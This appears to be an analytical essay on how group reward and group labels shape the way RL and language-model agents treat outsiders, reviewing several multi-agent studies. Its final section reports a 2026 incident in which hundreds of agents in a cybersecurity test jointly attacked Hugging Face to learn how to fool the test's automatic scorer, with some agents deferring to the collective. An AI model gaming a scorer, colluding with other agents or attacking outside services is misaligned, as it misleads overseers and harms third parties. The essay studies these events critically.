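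Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted, and when an agent's use of the beam changed, it nearly always increased. The agents had α = 0 and γ = 0, so their aggression didn't require any wish to harm a rival. Firing takes a step the agent could have used to move towards an apple, so it is worthwhile only if the rival's absence leaves enough extra apples, and a longer absence leaves more. When apples are plentiful, an agent can probably eat as many as it can reach even with the rival there.

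Leibo and colleagues' game had no teams, but a small calculation shows how group reward might change it. Suppose that two teams of two agents are gathering apples, that removing one rival frees F apples for the other three agents to share equally, and that the shooter misses k apples while firing. A selfish shooter gains F/3 and loses k, so firing is worthwhile when F is greater than 3k. With group reward, the teammate's share counts too, so the gain is 2F/3 and firing is worthwhile when F is greater than 1.5k. The agent would stop firing at its teammate but would fire at outsiders for half as many apples.

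In a second game by Leibo and colleagues, agents played wolves hunting prey. When one wolf caught the prey, every wolf close enough received the same reward. The wolves hunted together more when this reward was larger and when wolves farther away could also receive it. Neither game combined a shared reward with rivals whom the agents could attack.

### Helping other teams in the prisoner's dilemma

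Radke and colleagues studied teams in games that weren't contests. In their 2022 study, 30 agents played a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with randomly drawn partners. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, 5 or 10. Each agent could see its partner's team but not its partner's identity. Every agent received group reward. The researchers tested every division into equal teams, from a single team of 30 to 30 separate agents.

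With five teams of six and a benefit of 2, agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates and refuse outsiders, as expected from group reward. At benefits of 5 and 10, agents cooperated with both teammates and outsiders in every division into teams of two or more, and the population earned about as much as a single team of 30. At every benefit, agents without teams earned less than agents in teams.

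Radke and colleagues' agents could see which team their partner was on, so refusing to cooperate with outsiders was the better choice in all 18 combinations of benefit and team division that the researchers tried. The researchers calculated that agents had a reason to refuse in 13 of the 18, and the threshold that follows from their own definition of team reward gives nine, but both thresholds are for agents that can't see their partner's team.

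The agents didn't see what their partners chose and kept no record of how a team had treated them, so they couldn't retaliate against a team that refused to help outsiders. Repeated interaction therefore doesn't explain why they helped outsiders.

In their 2023 study, Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing reward makes an agent's reward signal less variable in any given situation, and that successful cooperation with teammates strongly encourages cooperation in general. Another likely reason agents help outsiders is that refusing gains them very little. In a team of five, if helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, refusing an outsider raises an agent's reward by 0.2, while a stranger's decision to help one of its teammates changes that reward by 1. Agents may not have detected the smaller change among the larger ones.

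If so, the agents helped outsiders because they learned imperfectly, and everyone gained from it. With five teams, random partners and a benefit of 5, agents gain 4 per game on average if they all cooperate with everyone, and 0.8 if they all help only their teammates. But each team would earn more by refusing outsiders, whatever the other teams did, and a better learner might discover this. The agents in these experiments were small neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 units each, so their cooperation with outsiders is weak evidence of how more capable agents would behave.

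### Mixing personal, team and system reward

In their 2023 study, Radke and colleagues also varied each agent's "credo", three weights that add up to 1 and apply to its own reward, its team's average and the average of the whole population. They tried 21 combinations of weights with 25 agents in five teams. They used nine versions of the game, which differed in the cost of cooperation and the chance of meeting a teammate, while the benefit of cooperation was always 5.

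In the version with a cost of 1 and equal chances of meeting each team, agents rewarded individually quickly learned to refuse everyone. Agents given system reward cooperated with everyone. Agents given group reward cooperated with teammates, and almost all also learned to cooperate with outsiders. Only the reward differed, so this is good evidence that group reward made agents more cooperative with outsiders than individual reward did.

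Agents with group reward learned to cooperate in five of the nine versions. When the cost of cooperating was 1, they still cooperated with a fifth of their weight on their own reward, but cooperation declined as the cost rose towards 3. The worst an agent can do to an outsider in this game is withhold help, so the experiment can't distinguish γ = 0 from a negative γ.

### Cleaning a shared river

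Both studies also used a game called Cleanup, in which six agents share a river and an orchard. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, but apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and cleaning it earns nothing directly. Agents have one beam for cleaning and another for punishing. Each version ran eight times.

Without teams, usually one agent cleaned and the other five relied on its work, so not many apples grew. When all six formed one team, usually four cleaned and only two picked apples. With two teams of three or three teams of two, the agents tended towards two cleaners and four pickers, which produced the most apples.

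The credo study found a similar pattern when agents mixed their goals. The table converts each set of weights into α and γ for three teams of two. For example, if an agent puts 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the average reward of all six agents, its own apple is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6, or about 0.33, to it. Anyone else's is worth 0.8/6, or about 0.13, which is 0.4 times as much, so α and γ are both 0.4.

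| Weight on own, team and system reward | α | γ | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | lowest of all 21 combinations |

The second and third rows are 33% and 30% higher than the first. Three other combinations that put most of the weight on the team, including pure group reward, also beat system reward by at least 30%. Radke and colleagues conclude that agents don't need to share all their interests to do well together.

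The agents in the second row, which has the highest reward in the table, valued outsiders exactly as much as teammates. They differed from agents with system reward only in giving extra weight to themselves, so the results don't show that indifference to outsiders raises everyone's reward. The better division of labour would also have raised the average that agents with system reward were trying to maximise, but Radke and colleagues think these agents got stuck. Four cleaners were already receiving a share of two pickers' apples, so they had little incentive to try picking. A personal stake in each apple led two of them to switch.

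Cleanup is also unusually favourable to outsiders, because a team that wants apples has to clean the river and can't stop other teams from benefiting. A team with γ = 0 therefore often helps everyone by pursuing its own interests. The results might be very different in a game where teams could fence off the orchard.

### Free-riding, fines and equality

Teams did take advantage of each other in Cleanup. With three teams of two and only two cleaners, at least one team contributes no cleaner. Suppose the cleaners come from different teams, each of the four pickers eats 600 apples, and teammates share rewards equally. Members of the team with two pickers then receive 600 each, while members of the other teams receive 300 each.

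Radke and colleagues measure equality with a score that is 1 when all agents earn the same. They report high equality for both team divisions, higher than among agents without teams. In the example above, the score would be 0.83, even though one team earns twice as much as the others by leaving them to clean. So the score can be high even when there is quite a lot of free-riding. Two teams of three can avoid this free-riding if each provides one cleaner, and Radke and colleagues did find less inequality with two teams than with three.

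The free-riding did not necessarily leave the other teams worse off than they would have been without teams or with system reward. When four agents clean and two pick 700 apples each, as in a typical run with system reward, everyone receives about 233. Members of the exploited teams in the example receive 300. A person who had to clean the river would probably choose the 300, though someone who cares about how teams treat each other may still object to the arrangement.

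Use of the punishing beam would be the clearest sign of hostility in Cleanup, because it is the only action meant to hurt another agent. Agents in the 2022 study rarely used the beam, and Radke and colleagues left it out of their analysis. This rare use fits the argument that agents with group reward ignore outsiders unless harming them benefits the team. However, the study doesn't report the number of shots or separate those aimed at teammates from those aimed at outsiders. The 2023 study reports no results for the beam.

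The rewards in the 2023 study also don't match its apple counts. Four pickers with about 600 apples each would give the six agents an average of 400, but the reported averages for these settings are about 300. The apple counts come from a single run, which may have been better than the others. The published figures also don't rule out that fines lowered the averages.

### Why the population's reward can't measure harm

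Radke and colleagues use population reward as their main measure of success in Cleanup, but it does not measure harm to outsiders. As with system reward, a pure transfer from one team to another leaves it unchanged, and it rises if one team gains 120 apples while another loses 100. An average can show that a population wastes less without showing which team ended up worse off.

A more direct test would train one team with group reward, relative group reward and system reward in turn, while keeping the environment and the outsiders' training the same. Researchers could then compare how much outsiders earn in each case and how often the team attacks them. The credo study comes closest, since it varied the weights within a fixed game and recorded how often agents helped outsiders in the prisoner's dilemma. But it gave every agent the same weights, so the outsiders' goals changed along with the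 team's, and it never gave outsiders a negative weight. Hide-and-seek and capture the flag in effect rewarded teams for their opponents' losses, but no team in those games could do well without conflict.

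## How language-model agents treat other groups and humans

The agents that gathered apples and cleaned rivers began training with random settings, so the way they treated outsiders came from the game and its reward. Language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people taking sides, such as football fans writing about a rival club. Training with rewards comes later, so an agent that runs on a language model may favour its own group even if nobody gave it group reward.

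The bias shows in what the models write. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that base models, which have learned only to predict text, tended to write approvingly about "us" and with hostility about "them". The researchers also measured both tendencies in human writing from four collections that developers use for training. Models with further training to follow instructions were less hostile to outsiders than base models of the same size, but their approval of insiders did not fall reliably. A model gives up nothing by writing a hostile sentence, so researchers have also tested how models share out points.

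### Sharing points with "humans"

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted Tajfel's minimal-group experiments for 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and randomly assigned them to two groups. In each trial, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns, and got nothing itself. Column 7 gave both recipients the same number of points. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, lower-numbered columns gave the insider more. In one version, column 7 gave each of them 12 points, while column 1 gave the insider 18 and the outsider 6.

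In a second condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and Wang and colleagues told them that everyone in the other group was human. No people took part, so it tested only how agents respond to that description. The table shows the average column that agents chose.

| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Two insiders | Insider and outsider, both agents | Insider and "human" outsider |
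|---|---|---|---|
| about 2 points | 6.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 point | 6.8 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| about half a point | 6.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 |

In the middle row, the agents' choices gave an insider about 14.8 points and an outsider agent about 9.2. When both recipients were insiders or both were outsiders, the agents chose column 7 or close to it, so the shift came from one recipient being an insider and the other an outsider. The shift was two to four columns when the outsiders were agents and at most 0.2 columns when they were supposedly human, too little to distinguish from chance.

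The choice of column 1 doesn't show whether an agent is neglecting the out-group or hates it. An agent that cared about insiders and gave outsiders no weight would choose column 1 every time, and so would one that wanted outsiders to lose. But the averages are well above 1, so many choices must have reflected some concern for the outsider or for equality. One agent chose column 1, which gave an insider 19 points and took 14 from an outsider, and explained its choice with "I want to support my own group member the most". That sounds like neglect, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

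Wang and colleagues think that the models picked up a general group bias from human text, and that a separate rule of fairness towards humans suppresses it. Two details of the prompts make this explanation less certain. The prompts gave the agents profiles as students at a boarding school, so an agent may have been playing a child who sides with classmates rather than acting as an AI that sides with other AIs. The agents were also told that their own result would depend on how others divided their points. This gave them a reason to expect favours from insiders, which is how Yamagishi explains favouritism in people.

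Wang and colleagues also say that the bias returns when agents are unsure whether the other side is human. They restored the bias deliberately, and a simple safeguard then removed it. But they show the effect of doubt only in those runs, so the experiment gives little evidence of how agents treat people online whose humanity nobody has confirmed or questioned.

### Labels and past behaviour

Wang and colleagues' agents had nothing to lose by favouring an insider. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, argues that this makes agents look more biased than they are. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models in about 4,400 small societies, most with eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between an insider and an outsider and kept a record of what it had given and received. The agents then made single decisions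 under varying conditions. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's.

When agents could keep no points, the group label alone produced a median favouritism towards insiders of about 6 points in the 12 models that responded most to it. When they could keep points for themselves, it fell to about 2, partly because they had fewer points left to divide. In one of Chen's tests, agents kept about four of their ten points and gave the insider about 2.6 more than the outsider, so the insider got about 4.3 of the remaining six, or 72%. When agents give away all ten points, a 6-point gap means the insider gets 80%. Measured as a share of the points given, the label's effect shrank much less than Chen's headline figures suggest.

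After ten rounds together, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured insiders more than they had with the label alone, and they extended this to strangers with the same label. Agents also kept fewer points after a history, which again leaves more room for favouritism. To find out what the agents were learning, Chen wrote some of the histories by hand, including one in which each group favoured itself and another in which the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table gives favouritism in points out of ten.

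| Model | Label only, nothing to keep | Label only, could keep points | Added by ten real rounds | After seeing each group favour itself | After seeing own group favour the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 7.6 | −8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
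| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Terra's bias ranged from 9 points in favour of its own group to 9 points against it, depending on what it had seen, so no fixed pair of weights α and γ can describe Terra. Chen concludes that the models conform to the behaviour they observe and have no lasting attachment to a group. When one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

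Conformity can't explain how favouritism starts, because agents have nothing to conform to in the first round. The group label probably starts it. Once a few agents favour insiders, others copy them, and a small bias can grow. Chen found that favouritism increased with the number of rounds on most models, and Wang and colleagues' agents also became more biased over repeated trials. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided their points evenly from the beginning, so neither had any favouritism to copy. This is reassuring only when such models interact with each other, because both readily copied favouritism when Chen's script supplied it. Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders but barely copied favouritism towards insiders.

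Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect entirely on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted under every rewording on nine stronger models. These agents could only give or withhold points, so even Terra's behaviour is not evidence of out-group hate.

### Threats and rivalry

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, simulated societies of language-model agents and separately varied threats to the groups' material interests and to their values. Material threats directly made agents more hostile. Threats to values had weaker effects, which came entirely through favouritism towards insiders, and increased hostility only when there was no material threat. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups limited escalation.

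This fits Brewer's view that attachment turns into hostility when people feel endangered, but it can't confirm that her view is true of people. The models were probably trained on a great deal of psychology, and Barrie and Törnberg, whom Chen cites, argue that researchers can't tell whether behaviour in such simulations is emergent or reproduced from the training text. Chen's scripted histories are less open to this objection, since an agent repeating the textbook result would not have turned against its own group. Abdurahman and colleagues also found separate internal representations of threat and hostility in the underlying model, and changing them changed what the agents did, so the link between threat and hostility is a real feature of the model, whatever its origin.

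Chen also tested whether an attack makes agents favour their own group more. For five scripted rounds, the other group excluded the agent's group, blamed it and took its points. The attack had no general effect on favouritism across the 15 OpenAI models. Some favoured insiders more, such as GPT-4o (by 2.4 points), and some less, such as GPT-5.1 (by 2.0 points). When there was a third, neutral group and agents could give up three of their ten points to leave their own, every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agent under attack did so. Most of those who left, across all models, joined the neutral group. An AI agent might be able to leave its group in this way, unlike the soldiers in Choi and Bowles's simulation or most people in a real war.

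At first sight, competition without an attack has a clearer effect on cooperation. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in three kinds of tournament. In the first, everyone played everyone without teams. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only their rivals. The third also had two competing teams, but agents played both rivals and teammates. The researchers ran each tournament five times on each of three small open models.

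| Share of moves that were cooperative | No teams | Rivals only | Rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that combining rivalry between groups with repeated interaction makes agents more cooperative. They acknowledge that the increase comes mainly from matches between teammates, which made up 6 of the 15 matches in the last tournament and none in the rivals-only condition. If Phi-4 treated its rivals the same way in both, and all matches lasted equally long, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would be enough to produce its overall cooperation rate of 43%. The increase could therefore have occurred without rivalry making any agent more cooperative. A tournament with teams but no competition between them would have tested this, but Tonini and Galke didn't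 include one.

The agents may also have been following instructions, since the prompts for the team tournaments told them to aim for the highest group score. Under the payoffs in the prompt, cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total by 1 or 3 points, depending on the teammate's move, and cooperating with a rival lowers it by 1 or 2. (The payoffs that Tonini and Galke list elsewhere differ slightly but favour the same choices.) An agent that worked out these effects would cooperate with teammates and not with rivals. Cogito, which did worst on questions about the game, also distinguished least between teammates and rivals.

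In the first round of each match, agents didn't know whom they were playing. Qwen3 and Phi-4 still cooperated more in the last tournament, at 39% and 43%, than in the other two, where neither exceeded 29%. Tonini and Galke interpret this as rivalry encouraging cooperation with strangers. But in the last tournament, two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so an unknown opponent was more likely to be worth helping.

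### Shared goals and missing outsiders

Instructing a model to help its team is only a substitute for group reward, which would change the model itself. A shared goal doesn't necessarily unite different models. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes games in which agents running on different model families talk freely and succeed or fail as a team. The agents cooperated less when the prompts labeled each agent with its model family. Tests with false labels on some agents traced the drop to the labels rather than to real differences between the models. Agents from different companies might therefore split into factions even when they share a task, though a developer could avoid some of this by leaving the labels out.

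Researchers have begun to tune language models on a shared score, but they have mostly studied whether teammates help each other. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had two agents each choose among options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner could reveal the unsafe option, and a partner that did so lost 0.10 and the chance to earn up to 0.35 on its own task. An automatic method then repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to raise their average score.

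Rewarding agents with a shared score raised the team success rate of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, from 22% to 100%, but it also taught them to stop helping each other. The share of agents that gave something up to help a partner fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in this game always looked best, and the new instructions described this pattern, so agents no longer needed help. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another.

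The game has no third party, so it can't show how the tuned agents would treat outsiders. Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of group reward and system reward for language models.

Malenfant's other results suggest that the researchers' choice of model would matter. In one test, an agent could give up some of its own payoff to benefit its partner, and Malenfant varied how much of the team's gain the agent itself received. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when it would end up slightly worse off and always helped when it would end up slightly better off, much as a selfish player would. When helping would leave them worse off, Claude Fable 5 still helped in 98% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46%, although both had worked out the payoffs correctly.

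### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of language-model agents cooperating against an outsider. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had found each other during OpenAI's cybersecurity test took part. The agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass tasks they could not solve.

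Harm to an outsider isn't enough to show out-group hate or an effect of group reward. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected to learn something useful, and an agent with γ at 0, or even slightly above it, could do the same. There is also no comparison group of agents trained with a different reward. The agents had an ordinary reason to cooperate as well, since many of them faced impossible tasks and a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all.

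The sacrifices some agents made for the group are harder to explain by self-interest, but some of these agents probably gave up little. Wijk and colleagues report that agents sometimes volunteered for risky experiments after concluding that their own results were already spoiled. Others may have deferred to the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the line "We should obey collective" from the reasoning of an agent that hesitated before agreeing to an experiment in which it would fail. That line supports obedience as an explanation at least as well as it supports group reward.

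A summary of the investigation by one of its members, Greenblatt (2026), also weakens a LessWrong writer's argument against group reward. That argument was based on a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and most of the rest came from an internal OpenAI model that outsiders can't test. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable.
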